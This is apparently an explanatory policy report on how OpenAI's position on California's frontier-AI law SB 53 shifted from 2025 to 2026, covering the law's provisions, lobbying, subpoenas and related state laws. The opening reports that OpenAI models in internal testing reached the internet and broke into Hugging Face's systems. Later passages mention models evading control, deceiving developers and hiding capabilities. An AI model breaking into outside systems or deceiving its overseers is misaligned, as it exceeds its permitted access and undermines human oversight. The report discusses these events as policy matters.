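# OpenAI and California's SB 53: from resisting the AI safety law in 2025 to asking for a stronger one in 2026

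## What does SB 53 require, and where did it come from?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. In August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to the governor proposing that California treat companies already following a federal or European framework as complying with its rules. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. A month earlier, it had disclosed that during internal testing, its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

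Four people are important throughout this report. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and its failed predecessor. Gavin Newsom, the governor, vetoed the earlier bill and signed SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly's privacy committee when it considered SB 53, and took the bill through its Assembly floor vote. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is in charge of the company's dealings with governments.

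### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, reached Newsom's desk in 2024 over OpenAI's opposition, and it would have required much more than disclosure. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds (10^26 computing operations and $100 million in cost), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

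The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, gives these figures.

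Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

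He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that any such law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

### From the working group to the signed law

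To get that evidence, Newsom turned that same month to three academics and policy experts: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the state should make developers publish information about their systems and should have ways of checking it.

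The working group argued for disclosure because developers know the most about the capabilities and risks of their own models, and the industry had not settled on norms for sharing that information. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a warning. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They also accepted that a law needs thresholds to decide whom it covers, and advised policymakers to plan to change both what the thresholds measure and their numerical values as the technology changed.

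SB 53 already existed by then in a much smaller form. When Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, it only stated an intent to legislate on frontier models. His amendments of 27 February added protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The duties to publish and report came on 9 July, when Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill in line with the working group's report, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

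The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May, before the bill contained its main duties, so the later votes are a better guide to support for the final law. After a last round of amendments narrowed the bill in early September, the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

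Several of the findings at the head of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat the working group's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency, but the legislature's version leaves out third-party evaluations, and the law does not require outside audits. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were measured in their statement for the Office of the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

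### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing, which may be long before the model is released. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, a threshold OpenAI far exceeds.

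The law Newsom signed still selects companies by size, a feature he had criticized in SB 1047, and adds a revenue test. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 could have barred a covered company from releasing a model, while SB 53 contains no such ban. But if a company promises in its published framework to hold back a dangerous model, SB 53 binds it to that promise.

Nearly everything in the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which has a test of scale and a test of cause. On scale, the risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On cause, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

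- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers the kind of event in which a model conducts a cyberattack on its own, but a risk of $50 million in damage from such an attack is too small to count. The California Legislature also excluded some harms outright. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage under the act. The definition also does not cover lawful activity by the federal government, or information that a model gives out when much the same information is publicly available elsewhere.

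### What a developer has to do

SB 53's central requirement, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write and publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and its use of third parties to test its conclusions. Another topic is risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

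The law sets no standard for the framework's content. Developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which called the whole approach "very light-touch". On that reading, a company could state that it uses no outside assessors and still meet the requirement. The framework has force because the company is legally required to follow it. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

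A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The system cards that AI companies commonly publish with new models can serve as the report.

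The law requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it. A model that stays inside the company needs no report.

The law separately requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this duty particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is on the market. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to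 staff with a specific need to know.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Most types of incident in the legal definition require actual harm. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, but Cal OES is only required to review those from developers. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary.

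The law's incident-reporting rules include a limited version of the harmonization OpenAI wanted in 2025. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then satisfy the state's reporting rule by following the federal one. This option does not apply to the framework or the transparency report, and it does not cover European rules.

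The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish their disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. In a retaliation case, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

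### Enforcement

The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a company fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. It also applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Only large frontier developers are liable for it, so a smaller company must report incidents but faces no fine under this clause if it doesn't.

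SB 53's penalties are small for the companies that face them. A single maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and OpenAI's revenue is many times larger. Under SB 1047, a first offence involving a model with $100 million in computing costs could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million.

SB 53 also overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject, but it does not apply where federal law displaces it (known as preemption).

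### The yearly review

The drafters expected the thresholds to become outdated. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may take less computing power to train and so fall below a fixed threshold. SB 53 therefore directs the California Department of Technology to study recent developments every year and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the law's scope. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider federal and international thresholds. It must also favor definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company know early whether the law will apply to it.

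The department can only recommend changes; making them requires a new act of the legislature. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation, with the new board's approval. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show, but the September amendments replaced it with the department's yearly report.

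The review is also narrower than the Office of the Governor of California suggested at the signing, when it described a duty to recommend "appropriate updates to the law". The statute limits the review to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is covered. It does not extend to the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the reporting deadlines, the penalties or the question of audits. Changing what developers must report therefore required an ordinary bill. Even on the three definitions, the department's first recommendations were not due until 1 January 2027, more than four months after OpenAI made its request.

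## What did OpenAI object to in 2025, and did it formally oppose the bill?

OpenAI never registered as an opponent of SB 53. The exemption it proposed in August 2025 would have let the bill pass while releasing OpenAI from the bill's requirements. A year earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047 outright.

### The 2024 letter against SB 1047

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 with the word "OPPOSE" in the subject line. In the letter, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, as it mostly does the telephone and the internet. He said the risk of AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon is a national security matter, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle it. He argued that states competing for the same few specialists would spread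 that expertise too thinly. States could still legislate on narrower subjects, he said, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and did not discuss how they would work.

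### Lehane's letter to Newsom

In July 2025, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their input on SB 53 (Project Liberty, 2025). On 11 August, OpenAI sent the governor a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which referred only to requirements "being contemplated in California" and didn't name SB 53. The bill was then before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and its supporters assumed the letter was about it. Because Lehane didn't name a bill, he didn't have to say which provisions OpenAI disliked, so Wiener's complaint about the 2024 letter applies even more strongly to this one.

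Lehane's main request was that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The code is voluntary and helps AI developers show they are following the EU's AI Act. CAISI evaluates what frontier models can do in areas that affect national security. OpenAI was well placed to use both routes, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

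In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous blogger nomadsvagabonds (2025) replied that Lehane used the word harmonization but was asking for substitution. Harmonization would align California's definitions with other governments' and cut duplicate paperwork while leaving the state its own power to enforce, whereas substitution would let developers comply with California's law by following someone else's framework. The criticism is fair, especially since Lehane proposed that a developer qualify by *signing* a framework and did not say it had to follow the terms. A CAISI agreement alone would also have been enough, even though such agreements are voluntary, deal mainly with national security testing and need not lead to public disclosure.

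Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit and one of three outside groups that sponsored SB 53. He too argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

Lehane's first argument for the proposal was that the EU code already imposed requirements similar to many of those California was considering. Both do involve written plans for managing severe risks. But Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that companies disclose these plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules, while SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version. The office also described SB 53's duty to report dangerous deception by AI systems as the first of its kind in the world.

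The overlap is also an argument against the exemption, because a company that has already written a safety plan for European regulators has done much of the work for California's, so complying with both should cost it less. OpenAI's support for the code was also recent. It had lobbied the European Commission to weaken the code before agreeing to sign it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025).

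Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford, and warned against a liability regime that might push them out of the state. Wiener had already agreed to much of this. In July, Bennett (2025) recorded in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the senator had accepted a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. Wiener's office also pointed out that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The final law eased the burden on mid-sized companies by raising the threshold for the main duties to $500 million, but it was slightly stricter for the smallest ones. A startup with less than $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have had no duties under the July plan, and it now has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models.

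In the letter, OpenAI warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires environmental review of many building projects. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) blamed CEQA for making housing dramatically harder to build, because people had not understood its broader effects. nomadsvagabonds answered that SB 53 had nothing like CEQA's lengthy project-by-project reviews and no way to block a particular project. That seems right if OpenAI was comparing how the two laws work, since SB 53 does not make a company wait for the state's approval before releasing a model. If OpenAI meant only that laws can have unforeseen effects, the point was true but would apply to any new law.

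Lehane's argument from federal expertise was better. He wrote that national bodies could carry out safety tests that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that depend on sensitive information. Even nomadsvagabonds accepted that California should not run its own tests of classified biological threats. In a passage Bennett quoted, Newsom's working group had suggested that states could draw on federal institutions' expertise for standardized risk evaluations. But SB 53 required companies to publish their own plans and tell the state about serious incidents, and did not require California to test any models. A state office can receive those documents without any expertise in nuclear weapons. Lehane's argument was a good reason for California to encourage federal testing, but not to give up public disclosure.

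Lehane's last argument was that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if inconsistent standards burdened their US competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. The China argument depends on the one about duplication, because he objected to *inconsistent* rules. It also depends on SB 53 being expensive to follow, and OpenAI put no figure on the cost.

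Anthropic, which develops Claude and is one of OpenAI's closest competitors, would face the same duties, but it endorsed the bill and disputed that the burden was large. In a letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its September analysis, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and it named OpenAI among those that had adopted similar approaches. It warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime, writing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

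Anthropic's support is good evidence that a leading developer could accept SB 53, though Anthropic was not neutral. Bennett noted that the company had recently used the same $100 million revenue threshold in describing its own proposal for transparency rules, so the bill was close to what it already wanted.

OpenAI's position had shifted somewhat since 2024, when Kwon argued that states should stay out of frontier safety. Lehane now invited California to "take the lead", provided it accepted other governments' frameworks in place of its own. PYMNTS called this a turnaround in strategy and linked it to the collapse of a Republican-led effort in Congress to pause state AI laws. OpenAI's preference for national rules had changed less. Its 12 August post still presented the country's choice as clear national standards or a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills.

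### The formal record

California's legislative committees list the organizations that take a position on a bill. In its analysis for the hearing on 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including Anthropic. It listed five opponents:

- the Business Software Association;
- the Chamber of Progress;
- the Consumer Technology Association;
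- the Los Angeles County Business Federation;
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

Four more groups opposed the bill unless it was amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Insights Association and TechNet. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on any of these lists. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

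It is unclear whether OpenAI opposed the bill through a trade group. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress both urged Newsom to veto it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, discussed Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, then reported that the two groups counted "some of those companies" as members, but did not say which company belonged to which group.

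The trade groups also differed from Lehane on small developers. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 left out small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lehane wanted California to exempt small developers, so the letter shouldn't be treated as a statement of OpenAI's views.

Accounts of OpenAI's position differed widely. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* listed OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, said both had signaled "soft support". Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI "did not endorse the bill", which is the most accurate of the three. Lehane's letter, which GovTech cited, shows that OpenAI wanted a way around rules like SB 53's, but it doesn't show that the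 company asked lawmakers to reject the bill.

None of this rules out private lobbying, since a company can press for changes without appearing on a committee's list. California's lobbying filings would not settle the question, because they show which bills a company lobbied on but not which amendments it wanted.

### Who asked for the September amendments?

SB 53 became much weaker in the weeks after Lehane's letter. The Appropriations Committee, which decides in secret which bills go forward, released an amended version on 29 August, and further changes followed by 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes since July were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose. These were some of the most important:

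| Provision | July 2025 plan | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
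| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers employees and contractors | Covers only employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarized confidentially for Cal OES |

The changes to the incident definitions would matter most to OpenAI a year later, and critics objected to them at the time. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of model weights should be a "huge red flag" in itself, because a stolen model makes later injuries possible.

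Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the newspaper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When reporters asked his office who was behind individual edits, a spokesperson replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

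The best evidence concerns the whistleblower provisions. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He did not name the companies. Encode, a sponsor of the bill, had reason to regret the change, but Gandhi said Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet went further, arguing in their joint letter that existing whistleblower law was enough.

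The same three groups told lawmakers in September that even a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before being penalized. These objections don't show that the groups brought about the cut from $10 million. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for that cut or for limiting reportable incidents to those that cause harm.

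The official files are of little help. The Senate Rules Committee gave the San Francisco Public Press letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. The newspaper also cited a Rolling Stone report that "the company" had worked to weaken SB 53, but the passage mentions both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so it is unclear which company this refers to.

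OpenAI therefore cannot be credited with any particular amendment. Lehane's letter did not ask for lower penalties, narrower incident definitions or fewer protected whistleblowers. His proposal was broader, since a company that California already treated as compliant would have had little reason to care about such details. According to Goldman, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn after the bill passed that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. That suggests the company had some involvement in the negotiations, but doesn't show what it asked for.

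### OpenAI's response to the signed law

When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it in terms that matched its own proposal. The company said California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", which it called the most effective approach to AI safety, but added the caveat "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The final law included some harmonization, though much less than Lehane had requested. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom called this a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. He wrote that if the federal government adopted national standards at least as protective as California's, further action would be needed to align the two.

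The pathway depends on Cal OES finding that a federal standard is substantially equivalent to the state's, whereas Lehane's proposal had no equivalence test. A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI would not qualify, because an agreement with one company is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document. OpenAI's statement made the clause sound broader than it is. There is no direct evidence that Lehane's letter led to the clause.

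OpenAI had not come to support state regulation in general, either. In comments on the law included in *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, Lehane argued that America leads best with "clear, nationwide rules" and that separate state approaches create friction and duplication.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

On 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after the signing, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode while lawmakers were debating SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI had served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

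The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk over the company's nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group. But OpenAI also demanded all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. In his view, OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to frighten its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them. He said he had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 to speak in detail so that the dispute would not distract from the bill's merits. He also came forward because Lehane claimed to have "worked to improve" the bill.

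Kwon gave OpenAI's side the same day. He said that Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit and funding it had not "fully disclosed" raised legitimate questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit and posted an excerpt that he said showed all of OpenAI's document requests. The Decoder also reported that he denied Calvin's allegations.

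Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53, said OpenAI had subpoenaed him and his organization too. He wrote that he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the company's restructuring. His complaint supports the charge that OpenAI's requests were very broad, but it does not show that SB 53 was the reason for them, because the conversations he described were about OpenAI's corporate structure.

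Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought there were many ways to engage productively on a bill like SB 53.

The two sides mainly disagree about motive. Kwon's explanation accounts well for the questions about Encode's funding, since Encode had taken Musk's side in court, but less well for the demand for *all* of its communications about a state bill. Some of those messages could have been relevant if OpenAI suspected that Musk was secretly directing Encode's lobbying, but a request limited to Musk would have covered that. The breadth of the request makes Calvin's suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to influence the vote. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI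 had not replied since.

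## Had OpenAI's position already moved before the incident?

Much of the change came before the incident. In mid-May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, the company endorsed an Illinois bill that went further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits. But it had not yet asked California to amend SB 53, and it still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety.

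### New York follows California

The Decoder reported that in October 2025, while defending OpenAI's subpoenas, Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". In the August 2025 letter, harmonization had meant letting companies meet California's requirements by signing up to a federal or European framework. By December, OpenAI was also welcoming another kind of harmonization, with states copying one another's laws.

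New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a version that would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a rewrite that repeated SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, secured some stricter terms. Companies in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a reasonable belief that one has happened will be enough to require a report.

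The final law dropped the ban on unsafe releases. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An early requirement for third-party evaluation was also removed after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

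Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. Lehane told the New York Times that a single federal standard was still the best approach, but that having New York alongside California was "a big step in the right direction".

That statement is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its position, because it was praising the rewritten act. Calvin argued in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI had weakened the New York bill, largely by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's. Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. This is a stronger claim than his earlier one to have "worked to improve" SB 53, but he still didn't identify any provision he had changed. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

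Supporting SB 53's approach in New York therefore meant supporting the weaker of two options. Bores told City & State New York that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety".

### The federal attempt to block state laws

During the same months, the White House and much of the tech industry were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a pause on state AI laws. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise signaled that a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, had failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

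President Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding, including broadband grants, from states that kept such laws, and directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules. The White House's recommendations for that law, published in March 2026, called for preempting "cumbersome" state laws, according to CSIS.

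Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes the order as the result of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That account ties OpenAI to the campaign for preemption, but not to the decision to attempt it by executive order. In March 2025, OpenAI had told the White House in a footnote that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) suggested that this footnote could undermine the order's legal basis.

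SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. In February, Wiener said it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek state regulation despite the executive order.

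### Leading the Future

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile funding Leading the Future, a super PAC campaigning against state AI laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group's other backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. By late 2025 it had raised more than $100 million and launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

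Its targets included Bores, who was running for Congress. The group called the legislature's version of RAISE a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. By May 2026, the group had spent well over $1 million against him, Politico reported.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that the money is Brockman's own, not OpenAI's. The group's spending therefore doesn't represent company policy and shouldn't count as evidence that OpenAI secretly opposed the laws it praised. But it helps explain why safety advocates distrusted that praise. OpenAI welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December, yet a group funded by the company's president tried to end the bill sponsor's bid for Congress.

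### The alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The framework requires extra safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

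OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed.

Both parts are open to challenge. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Calvin said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

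None of this proves a violation, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But OpenAI had written the framework itself and could revise it, so it could easily have clarified the passage before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

Three days after Nolan's article, Lehane called SB 53 and RAISE "landmark" laws in a Fox News opinion piece, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026). He proposed "one rulebook with two clear roles", in which the federal government would set the safety standard for the most powerful models and states would handle matters such as consumer protection, civil rights and AI in schools. SB 53 and RAISE are themselves state laws on frontier safety, but Lehane argued that New York and California,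 by matching each other, were helping to create "a de facto national standard" and a path to federal action.

Lehane also argued that states acting alone often have to rely on liability, which punishes companies after the harm is done. That doesn't describe SB 53 well, because the law relies on disclosure.

### Two Illinois bills

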